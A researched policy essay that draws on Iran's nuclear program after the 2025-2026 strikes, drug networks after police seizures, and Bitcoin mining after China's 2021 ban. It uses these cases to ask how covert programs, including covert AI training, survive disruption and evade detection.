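*Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Israel controlled the air over Iran but had no bomb that could reach Fordow. The United States had one, the GBU-57, which weighs about 13.6 tonnes and needs a B-2 bomber to carry it. American aircraft dropped twelve on Fordow and two on the shallower halls at Natanz. Because Iran had built Fordow so deep, Israel could not attack it decisively unless the United States agreed to take part.

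A plant deep underground still depends on ventilation, electricity and entrances, which an attacker can target. The bombs at Fordow struck around two ventilation shafts, and Albright and colleagues say that Iran would have to repair or rebuild the ventilation before it could use the plant again. At Isfahan, American missiles hit the tunnel entrances. But neither the attacker nor anyone else outside Iran can tell how much survived in the tunnels.

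Pickaxe Mountain is deeper than Fordow and may be out of reach of air strikes, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank, favours a hard line on Iran, but other analysts also doubt that a GBU-57 could destroy the site completely. *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) links recent work at a test site in New Mexico to the problem of attacking such a target.

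### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) records that the strikes damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. The strikes also hit Karaj again, as well as a uranium-ore processing plant at Ardakan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis* (2026). *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the attacks wrecked critical facilities and killed people central to the weapons effort.

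The war continued after the heaviest fighting ended in April. On 17 June Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final deal. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a summary of the IAEA's November report by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

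In February, the IAEA described regular, unexplained activity at bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the plants hit in either war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Both statements can be true if people at the sites were clearing, guarding or retrieving things.

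### What remained in late 2026

The most important unknown is what has happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the first attack began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By the agency's usual yardstick, this 60% stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels is also unaccounted for.

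The 60% stock matters so much because enriching uranium to that level takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A few hundred advanced centrifuges, about 2% of the number Iran lost in June 2025, could enrich enough of it for one bomb within weeks. The stock resembles a backup of an AI model's weights in that it is small, easy to move and the product of most of the work needed, although it cannot be copied.

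Iran kept some of its uranium enriched to 60% in the tunnels at Isfahan before the attacks. The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA first told its member states this in a confidential report in February 2026. In November 2025 the agency thought the stocks were still at their pre-war sites, although Iran could have moved them within those sites. Iran has since reopened one of the Isfahan entrances and placed thick barriers in front of it to protect against cruise missiles. Other possible storage sites are Fordow, Pickaxe Mountain and a neighbouring set of tunnels that Iran dug in 2007.

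Isfahan may also contain a complete enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors still have not confirmed the plant's location. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges survived, either. The figure of 22,000 covers only installed machines, and Iran had been making others since 2021 without inspectors in its workshops.

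Iran has continued digging at Pickaxe Mountain. In September 2025 construction there was neither expanding nor speeding up, according to *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025). A year later, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more activity than at any earlier time. Crews had reinforced the entrances, paved the roads and removed excavated rock. NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved centrifuges and parts inside in autumn 2025, but that CSIS analysts could neither confirm nor rule this out.

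Iran does not appear to be enriching uranium at Pickaxe Mountain yet (Gulf News, *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). Trump said on 26 November that the United States had seen no "real activity" there, but would hit the site if strikes resumed (Rai, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, 2026). He may have meant nuclear work, since commercial satellite images clearly show construction.

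In the same week, the Institute for Science and International Security described another tunnel complex, at Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Work there began in mid-December 2025 and has gone unusually fast. The institute does not know the site's purpose but cannot exclude a nuclear one, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026). Iran has many military tunnels, so the location alone is weak evidence of a nuclear purpose.

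Inspectors can visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. In 2025 Iran also let them into some other unbombed sites, but never into the bombed ones. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo that was meant to restore access. Iran cancelled it ten weeks later, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

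### A decisive setback or a blindfold

The argument that the attacks succeeded rests on how little Iran has visibly rebuilt. American officials said the June 2025 strikes had set the programme back about two years, while a leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. Sixteen months later Grossi had seen no reconstruction, so the lower figure looks wrong for the large plants, though the second war must have contributed to the delay. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports the institute's finding that Iran had no identifiable route to making weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants. Iran would need to import many of the parts to rebuild them, and UN sanctions returned in autumn 2025.

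Critics reply that the attacks ended inspections, which were the best source of information about the programme. Inspectors had routine access to Iran's enrichment work for 23 years and spent over 1,000 person-days a year checking it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. CSIS analysts accept that the strikes slowed Iran but say it now deliberately keeps its programme opaque.

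The attacks gave Iran a motive and an excuse for this. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, and both wars did follow critical IAEA findings, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* points out. In November 2026 Iran also objected to a $20 million American reward for information about its nuclear work, which it said could tempt inspectors to spy. That month, a deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not see the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met.

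Inspectors had already lost some access to Iran's programme before the bombing. Iran closed its workshops to them in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022, although the first of these restrictions followed an assassination and repeated sabotage. In June 2025 the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* predicted that Iran would respond even to a formal censure with more nuclear activity or less cooperation. But inspectors were still visiting Iranian sites almost daily until the bombing started, so the strikes turned a partial loss of access into a nearly complete one.

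On the available evidence, the attacks crippled Iran's ability to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Whether they stopped it from making a few nuclear bombs is much less certain, because that would take only part of the missing uranium and a small hidden plant. Iraq's programme ended in 1991 because inspectors went in after the bombing and dismantled what was left, but the attacks on Iran drove inspectors out. Their return would not settle the matter quickly. They could weigh the uranium and compare it with the stock recorded in June 2025, but they have no reliable count of the centrifuges Iran has made since 2021.

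## Drug networks and online black markets after seizures

Iran's programme has continued after repeated losses partly because the state pays for repairs and can keep inspectors out. Drug traffickers have no such protection, and police seize their goods and premises and arrest their colleagues far more often. Police also tap their phones, so criminologists can sometimes follow a group month by month after a loss. The comparison is imperfect because most of this evidence concerns lost shipments, which traffickers can reorder, rather than the loss of a means of production such as a plant.

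### When a conspiracy ends

On 18 November 1997, police in Nevada stopped a truck and found a large quantity of illegal drugs. The two drivers agreed to help with a sting. According to LexPlug's summary of *United States v. Jimenez Recio*, they took the truck to its original destination, a mall in Idaho, and paged a contact, who said that someone would come for it. Several hours later, Francisco Jimenez Recio and a man named Lopez-Meza arrived in a car. Jimenez Recio drove off in the truck and Lopez-Meza in the car, and police arrested both.

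Juries twice convicted two men of conspiring to possess and distribute drugs that the police had already seized. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a conspiracy ended once the police had defeated its object, even if its members didn't know. Under that rule the men were guilty only if they had joined before the seizure, and the court found too little evidence that they had. The US Supreme Court rejected the rule in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003). Justice Breyer wrote that the essence of a conspiracy is an agreement to commit an unlawful act, and that the agreement can continue after the drugs are seized. The Court added that people who have agreed on one crime are more likely to commit others together and less likely to give up crime. The Ninth Circuit had worried about stings in which an arrested man phones all his acquaintances for help and the police arrest whoever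 comes. The Supreme Court replied that the law already forbids entrapment. Justice Stevens dissented in part, only because he thought the government had challenged the rule too late.

A seizure therefore does not by itself end a conspiracy in American law. This rule concerns guilt and is little help in predicting whether a group can carry on. The Idaho group had no chance of selling its load, because it had lost the cargo and its drivers were working for the police, yet the conspiracy legally continued. Judging whether a group will survive in practice also requires knowing what people, money and equipment it has left. The ruling also concerned conspirators who did not know of the seizure, whereas those who do know can decide to stop.

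### Eleven seizures in Montreal

The Caviar network, which imported hashish and cocaine through Montreal, kept operating despite repeated seizures. Over about two years, from 1994 to 1996, the Montreal police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and agencies in six other countries seized 11 shipments and deliberately made no arrests until the end.

Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, used phone taps to reconstruct how the network changed. It became less centralised under police pressure, and different people became important at different times, so a police list of key figures from the first months would have been a poor guide to who mattered in the last months.

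According to the notes to the *Caviar* dataset, investigators heard 318 names and judged that 110 of these people belonged to the trafficking operation. The network had 15 members in the first of the investigation's eleven phases, 33 in the third and 41 in the last. It clearly did not shrink as the seizures mounted, but how much it grew is less certain, because the police may have found more phones to tap. The transcripts also come from evidence at the trials of 22 participants, so they probably cover those people's contacts best.

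The seizures alone did not break the group because they cost it money but left everyone free to arrange the next delivery. The amount lost is unclear, since Morselli (2009), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug-Importation Network*, had to value the drugs at wholesale prices, which overstates the importers' losses. He also tried to find out how the members divided those losses, but their conversations were too ambiguous. The division matters because a group that makes one investor pay for every failure will presumably fall out sooner than one that spreads the cost.

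The network survived the seizures but collapsed when the police later made arrests. Morselli and Petit suggest that its flexibility, which criminologists usually regard as a strength, may have made the collapse worse. A likely reason is that members used tapped phones to arrange their changes, so the police could identify each new contact as a suspect and see which members could replace one another. Without the wiretaps, the police would have learned much less from the same seizures.

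### Efficiency and secrecy

Traffickers need to talk to each other to coordinate, but the police can overhear them. Manzi (2026) describes how a closely connected organisation can move large volumes quickly and shift people between jobs, but is easier to detect than a slower, compartmentalised one.

Suppose six traffickers all deal directly with one another. They have 15 links, and any message needs only one call, but any one of them can betray the other five. If they form a chain instead, they have five links and nobody knows more than two others. A message from one end to the other then takes five calls, and it won't arrive if anyone in between is in jail.

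The Caviar network leaned towards efficiency. *A Synthetic Network Generator for Covert Network Analytics* (2020) finds that Caviar's managers had strong ties to the people in their own groups, which made the groups easier to manage. Ciel, another Montreal network, imported hashish from Jamaica and had a fundamentally different structure, which apparently put more weight on security.

An arrest can make a group more secretive. In June 2009 Italian police arrested a central member of a ring that smuggled cocaine and hashish from Spain, while investigators on a separate case kept listening to the others for another year. Police had already seized half of the ring's shipments without stopping it. After the arrest, members' average number of direct contacts fell from 4.6 to 3.2, and one leading trafficker began passing messages through an intermediary. The ring sent fewer shipments but kept working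 until police arrested most of its members in 2010. It had become safer but less productive, as the trade-off between security and productivity would predict, although losing the arrested man's transport company must also have reduced its business.

Many illegal businesses avoid the problem by staying very small. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), a collection of research summaries, includes a study of the black market in cigarettes in Germany in the 1990s. Customs had only one suspect in 91.6% of its cases, and never more than 17. This may partly be because street sellers are easier to catch than wholesalers. Even so, one person can make a living smuggling cigarettes, whereas running a uranium enrichment plant takes a team.

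### Simulated arrests

Police can remove a person from a network only once, so real cases rarely show whether removing someone else would have worked better. In simulations, researchers can rerun the same case with different arrests. In a well-known example summarised by Public Safety Canada, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) reconstructed a criminal network using intelligence from a Dutch police unit and arrest records from the same region for 2008 to 2012, then kept only the people involved in growing cannabis.

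Growing cannabis takes a chain of jobs, and some workers are much easier to replace than others. Researchers identified coordinators and the owners of "growshops", which supply growers, as the people who held the chain together. They also thought the network was vulnerable to losing specialists, such as the people who tamper with a building's electricity supply.

The simulation removed people from the network in five ways. Two targeted those with the most valuable connections, two targeted those with valuable skills or roles, and one removed people at random. The remaining members then reorganised to make up for the loss, following one of three sets of recovery rules.

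None of the five strategies broke the network, and some made it more efficient. This is probably because the network had been running inefficiently, with nothing forcing it to change, until the removals made it reorganise. Duijn and colleagues argued that a more efficient network gradually becomes more visible, so the police get new chances to identify the replacements if they keep up the pressure for long enough. They also found that a recently formed network is easier to disrupt than an old one.

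Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about visibility. They used Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to build a model in which people weigh the profits of crime against its risks and choose whom to work with. In the model, arresting people who connected many others reduced crime at first, but the effect faded. Some interventions left the network less visible and more active, which they call "criminal opacity amplification". The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) explains that the network tends to split into smaller, more specialised groups.

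The two studies probably disagree because they model recovery differently. Survivors who mainly look for replacements make new contacts and become easier to find, but if they can also protect themselves by dropping contacts, the police lose track of them. The Italian ring did drop contacts, at least for a while. The Caviar network also spread out, but by the end the police could hear more of its members than at the start.

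Other simulations give mixed results. In *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, a street gang became more compact as it recovered, which fits the Dutch cannabis study better. In the tests in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), removing the go-betweens who linked otherwise separate people broke up networks in the fewest steps, a more encouraging result for the police. All these results depend on assumptions about how frightened people choose their partners, and wiretaps like those in Montreal give only a few chances to check those assumptions.

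### Recovery of the trade and recovery of the group

Van Elteren and colleagues first describe Operation Venetic, which led to more than 800 arrests as the British part of a 2020 international police operation against users of an encrypted phone service. Within months, Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon rebounded to record levels, though competitors may have taken over from the groups that had lost members.

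Large seizures are also a doubtful measure of a market. The *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) from GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime, finds that the amount of cocaine seized at major European ports has fallen without the market shrinking significantly. Presumably, seizures can also rise while a market holds steady.

Trade can move to another place as well as to other people. Criminologists call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Giommoni cites a cocaine route to Europe through Africa, which emerged after the Dutch authorities tightened controls on an existing route. Such a move does little for a government that wants less cocaine, but a government that wants to stop a particular organisation may have gained a great deal, because the people on the new route may have no connection to those on the old one.

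### Online drug markets

On an online drug market, sellers advertise to buyers they never meet. Silk Road, the best-known early one, used Tor, software that hides the location of servers and users, and accepted only Bitcoin. The police caught its owner by exploiting his carelessness rather than by breaking the site's encryption, according to research summarised by Public Safety Canada.

In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States seized Silk Road 2.0 and several other markets in Operation Onymous. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, but the rest moved to markets the police had missed. The trade recovered within months. A market's operators need only servers and software, which are cheap to replace, and customers can reach a new market once they have its address.

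In 2017, Operation Bayonet exploited users' habit of moving to another market after a seizure. The Dutch police secretly took control of a market called Hansa in June. At the beginning of July, police took down AlphaBay, then the largest market, without announcing it. Its users looked for an alternative, and within days Hansa was receiving about eight times as many new members as before. The Dutch police ran Hansa for about a month, collecting users' messages and delivery addresses, and then closed it and revealed what they had done.

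After an ordinary closure, a seller can open an account on another market under the same name and prove his identity with the same encryption key. His old ratings may still bring him customers. After Operation Bayonet, however, a familiar name could belong to someone the police had identified, or to a police officer. A cautious seller therefore had reason to start again under a new name, giving up a reputation that might have taken years to build. Buyers also had to consider that the police might be running the next market. New servers could not solve either problem. Users still moved to other markets, so the damage to trust slowed the trade without ending it.

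Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, support the idea that uncertainty can do more harm than removing important people. They built a simulation from 16,847 drug deals between 7,295 users of a real market and attacked it by deleting its most important members, deleting many weakly connected ones, or flooding it with noisy signals. Deleting important members worked when the attack was large. When an attack reached only a small part of the market, the other two methods deterred more buyers and more deals. A simulation cannot show how long real buyers would stay away, but it suggests that police with limited resources should not automatically target the most important members.

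### Leaks as more people know

A hidden group can also lose its secrecy without any police work, because one of its own members talks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how this risk grows with the number of people who know. If N people keep a secret for t years, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, then the chance L that it has come out is:

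L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year. When the risk is small, it is roughly N × p × t, so doubling either the number of people or the number of years doubles it.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The last column of the table applies each estimate to a group of 1,000 people over five years.

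| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p | Chance that 1,000 people leak within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 | 2% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 | 2% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 66% |

Grimes used the lowest of these values to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. He calculated that keeping the risk of a leak below 5% would limit a secret to 2,531 people over five years, 1,257 over ten or 502 over twenty-five. But the FBI value is 60 times higher, and the table shows how much the results depend on which value is used. The formula also caps the yearly rate at 1, so however many people know the secret, the chance of exposure takes at least about three years to reach 95%.

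Three days after publication a reader using the name nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out an error. Grimes had also applied the formula to groups that shrink as their members die, and had multiplied the whole period by the rate at its end. As a result, the chance that the secret had already come out rose and then fell, which is impossible. The reader compared it to dead patients coming back to life. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes added up the changing risk over time instead:

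L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

Here N(s) is the number of people who know at time s. The curves now always rise. His main results did not change, because they assumed groups of constant size. He used the corrected formula again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

The more serious objections concern the data. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three cases are secrets that were exposed, and that nobody can count the ones that weren't. This could make p too high. Grimes counted entire workforces, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, which could make p too low. If only 300 of them had known about PRISM, p would be about 100 times higher. There is no way to tell which error is larger. Hagen also reports an argument by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith that the people who exposed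 the three scandals were not conspirators at all. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, since they worked for the institutions involved.

Hagen's best objection is that a leak is often not enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and little happened. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had far more effect because he brought documents. Documents would matter in the same way for a whistleblower at a secret AI project. The Iraqi engineer who defected in 1991 was so useful because inspectors already had pictures of the plants he described and the right to visit them.

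Grimes's formula is most useful for showing that secrets generally become harder to keep as more people know them and as time passes. Its numbers are too uncertain to rule out a programme of a given size. Iraq's nuclear programme employed thousands of people and still hid its main enrichment plants from inspectors until after the 1991 war.

Each member's chance of leaking, p, probably changes after police arrest others in the network. Grimes suggested that rapid removals might cause panic and make the remaining members more likely to talk. In his example, half the members disappear every five years, while each survivor becomes twice as likely to leak. The two effects nearly cancel, so the shrinking group is about as likely to leak as one that has kept all its members. He had no data on how strong the panic would be. The three scandals he studied don't provide any, because the people who exposed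 them were not bargaining with a prosecutor. In the Jimenez Recio case, by contrast, both drivers began cooperating with the police after their truck was stopped.

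## Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, miners still owned their machines but were no longer allowed to run them there. Their problem differed from that of drug traffickers, who can usually order another shipment when they lose one. No other known case involves so much computing hardware leaving its sites so quickly.

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess randomly at the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The first miner to find an answer adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. The network's total guessing speed is its hashrate, which analysts measure in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

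### The fall and recovery of the network

China's share of world mining was already shrinking before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) puts it at 75.5% of the hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, using data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Chinese miners also had practice in moving. Every year many took their machines from Xinjiang, where they ran mainly on coal power, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. Over the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%.

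The crackdown began in May 2021, and most miners soon switched off. Global hashrate fell by 38% in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) puts the loss at 51%, and *SoK* (2022), a survey of how decentralised blockchains are, reports a 65% drop in one month, from 197 to 68 EH/s. Part of the difference between these estimates probably comes from comparing single days, because daily hashrate estimates vary widely.

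Bitcoin's hashrate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021) reports that by early September the hashrate had risen by as much as 55% from its level in early July. On 21 December, about six months after the low, it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

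The recovery of Bitcoin's hashrate does not show that the Chinese miners recovered. Bitcoin pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines take part, so when some leave, the others earn more. If 38% of the hashrate disappears, each remaining machine can expect to earn about 61% more coins once the network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that these higher rewards attract new miners in countries without a ban, and that the hashrate should eventually recover unless the ban permanently changes Bitcoin's price. Given enough time to manufacture new machines, the network could have recovered even if the Chinese miners had scrapped all of theirs. Drug markets can likewise recover even if the groups that police broke up do not.

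Cambridge's figures show how the shares of five countries changed:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The shares in the August column overstate how much hardware had crossed a border by then. Removing China's 46% would by itself have raised the American share from 16.8% to 31%. But American hashrate also grew in absolute terms, from 26.18 EH/s in June to 42.74 in August and 70.97 in January. It had been growing quickly before the ban, so only part of the increase can have come from China. CNBC reported in December 2021 that one company, Foundry, had helped bring more than $400 million of mining equipment from China to North America.

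Other machines went overland to Kazakhstan. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of them crossing the border from China. Companies had run industrial cryptocurrency mines in Kazakhstan since 2017, and even the smallest of these companies received calls from Chinese owners looking for space for their machines.

How Chinese miners fared depended largely on their size. According to CNBC, the biggest firms had money and foreign contacts, and many shipped machines and staff abroad. Some left their old equipment in Asian warehouses and ordered new machines for the new sites, which is reconstitution rather than relocation. Small miners often stayed and hid. Medium-sized firms did worst. Their electricity use was too conspicuous for them to restart at full capacity, and machine prices had collapsed because so many owners were selling.

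### Why China's share fell to zero and came back

Nobody counts mining machines directly, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of mining from data supplied by a few mining pools, according to its *Methodology*. A pool combines the guesses of many miners and divides the earnings among them, so it can see the internet address from which each miner connects. The pools add up the hashrate by country and send Cambridge the totals. Cambridge assumes that the rest of the world's hashrate is distributed among countries in the same proportions as this sample, which has covered between 32% and 38% of the total.

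A miner can defeat this method by connecting through a server in another country. Ireland and Germany together appeared to have over 9% of the world's hashrate in August 2021, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either.

CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) points out that the method put China's share at 34.3% in June, zero in July and August, and 22.3% (30.47 EH/s) in September. Cambridge thought it unlikely that miners had found or built enough hidden sites for that in a month. It thought it more likely that many had never left, or had restarted quickly, and had hidden behind foreign servers during the summer until they felt safe enough to use servers inside China. They had a financial reason to switch, because a longer connection delays a miner's answers, and an answer that arrives too late earns nothing.

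This explanation is convincing, partly because the total hashrate is much harder to fake than its location. The fall in June shows that a great many machines really did stop. Some small operators told CNBC that they switched off for a few weeks and then returned with more precautions. Some of the Chinese machines that contributed to the partial recovery over July and August may have been running in China, not overseas as Rauchs had inferred.

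For two months, the best public data wrongly indicated that the ban had completely succeeded. Investigators who rely on a programme's ordinary traffic to find it would face the same problem after a raid, because that is when operators at the remaining sites have the most reason to change their habits.

### How miners hid and how the authorities found them

Underground miners in China hid mostly by keeping each site small. They spread their machines across many places, including factories that already used a lot of electricity, or took power from small rural dams that were not connected to the main grid. They also disguised their internet traffic, sometimes with help from foreign mining pools.

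CNBC interviewed a miner it called Ben, who had about 1,000 machines on the grid, scattered around the country, and another 5,000 at two hydropower sites in Sichuan. The sites had capacities of 12 and 8 megawatts, and Ben considered anything above one megawatt sizable at the time. When local officials phoned a power plant about suspicious activity, its owner covered for him. Ben switched off for a few days and then resumed.

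The authorities looked for unusual electricity use and connections to known mining pools. The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) reports that state-owned internet providers could match those connections to customers, and that some small miners received a phone call and then an inspection. Miners who hid inside someone else's factory also had to trust the people there not to report them. In Zhejiang province, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency penalised nearly 50 people for mining with public resources.

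These searches found many miners, but those miners did not necessarily do much mining. Jiangsu province announced in October 2021 that it had detected over 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining, 21% of them in government agencies, public schools and enterprises. Together they used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 11 megawatts for the whole province. That is slightly less than the capacity of Ben's larger site, and only 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as an electric kettle.

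In September 2021, China's economic planning agency and ten other authorities jointly ordered an end to mining, according to Forkast. Two months later, Chinese users could not reach some of the world's largest pools because someone, presumably the authorities, was misdirecting their connections. CoinDesk's *China’s Qihoo 360 Built Crypto Mining Monitoring Software to Support Crackdown* (2021) reports this and an estimate by Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, that 109,000 mining addresses were active on an average day that November. Blocking the pools could affect thousands of sites at once without anyone finding them. It works only against a group whose sites all depend on the same outside service, and miners could get round it by disguising their connections.

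### Mining in China in 2025 and 2026

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* stops in January 2022. More recent estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners. Luxor combines pool data with information on machine sales and the software the machines run, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Its estimates are probably less sensitive to disguised traffic than Cambridge's, but they depend on how Luxor weighs the three kinds of evidence.

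Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimates that China had 14.1% of the world's hashrate in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s. Only the United States and Russia had more. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that industry sources believed much of China's hashrate was in Xinjiang, where brokers had been sending large batches of machines. There were unconfirmed rumours of police raids there.

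In December 2025 Jack Kong, a former co-chair of the machine maker Canaan, said that the network had lost about 100 exahashes per second (EH/s) in a day and that China had shut down at least 400,000 machines. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked this against the mining pools' own figures. The largest falls were at two pools that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had led to power cuts. Nearly all the pools recovered within days, but one of Chinese origin was still down about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag concluded that the lasting loss in Xinjiang was in the low tens of EH/s. It added that some miners may have switched off during the inspections and later resumed, so the final figure may understate how many sites the crackdown reached. In its view, officials had tolerated discreet mining in Xinjiang until some operators boasted about it on social media.

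The government renewed the ban in February 2026. According to Liao, Xia and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, a notice from eight authorities replaced the main 2021 notice on virtual currencies but still forbids new mines and requires officials to inspect and close existing ones. ChainCatcher reports that the notice also bars manufacturers from selling mining machines within the country. This sales ban could matter more than the inspections, since the four companies that make most of the world's mining machines were all based in China when *SoK* surveyed them in 2022.

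By mid-2026 China's hashrate had fallen to about 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the global total, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Philpot, who works for Luxor, attributes the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. But Bitcoin's price had halved since October 2025, and miners everywhere were switching off old machines. In the latest quarter China lost about 4% of its hashrate, while the United States, where mining is legal, lost 8%. In the previous quarter's edition, Philpot estimated that the December shutdowns had taken about 13% of Chinese capacity offline, close to TheEnergyMag's figure of 20 EH/s, and that operators had responded by moving instead of quitting.

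### Kazakhstan and Iran

Miners who moved to Kazakhstan soon had trouble there too. The country's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts followed, then a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had only about 15 EH/s, although the global hashrate had grown about fivefold. Philpot lists electricity rationing and action against illegal operators among the reasons for the decline. Moving abroad had protected the miners from Chinese officials but made them depend on a foreign government whose policy could also change.

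Bitcoin mining in Iran had close links to the state, which used subsidised electricity to earn Bitcoin and get round sanctions. After the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026, which hit energy infrastructure as well as military sites, Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s and stayed there for months. Philpot blames the unstable grid, though the data cannot show how many machines were broken, unplugged or being moved elsewhere. An attacker may be able to stop computing across a whole country by disrupting its power supply, without knowing where the machines are.

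### How far the comparison applies to AI

A mining machine receives a short description of the puzzle and occasionally sends back a short answer, so Ben could spread his machines among friends' premises and each would work as well as before. An AI programme could not spread out its training chips so easily, because they exchange data constantly. Researchers are looking for ways to train across many small sites.

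Mining machines also earn money as soon as someone plugs them in. Kevin Zhang of Foundry called them "money printers", and their owners had reason to accept a poor site for a few months if it had cheap electricity. An unfinished AI model earns nothing, so a covert training programme needs a sponsor who will keep paying during the interruption. When one miner stops, the others earn more coins, but a training run gains nothing when a data centre in another country closes.

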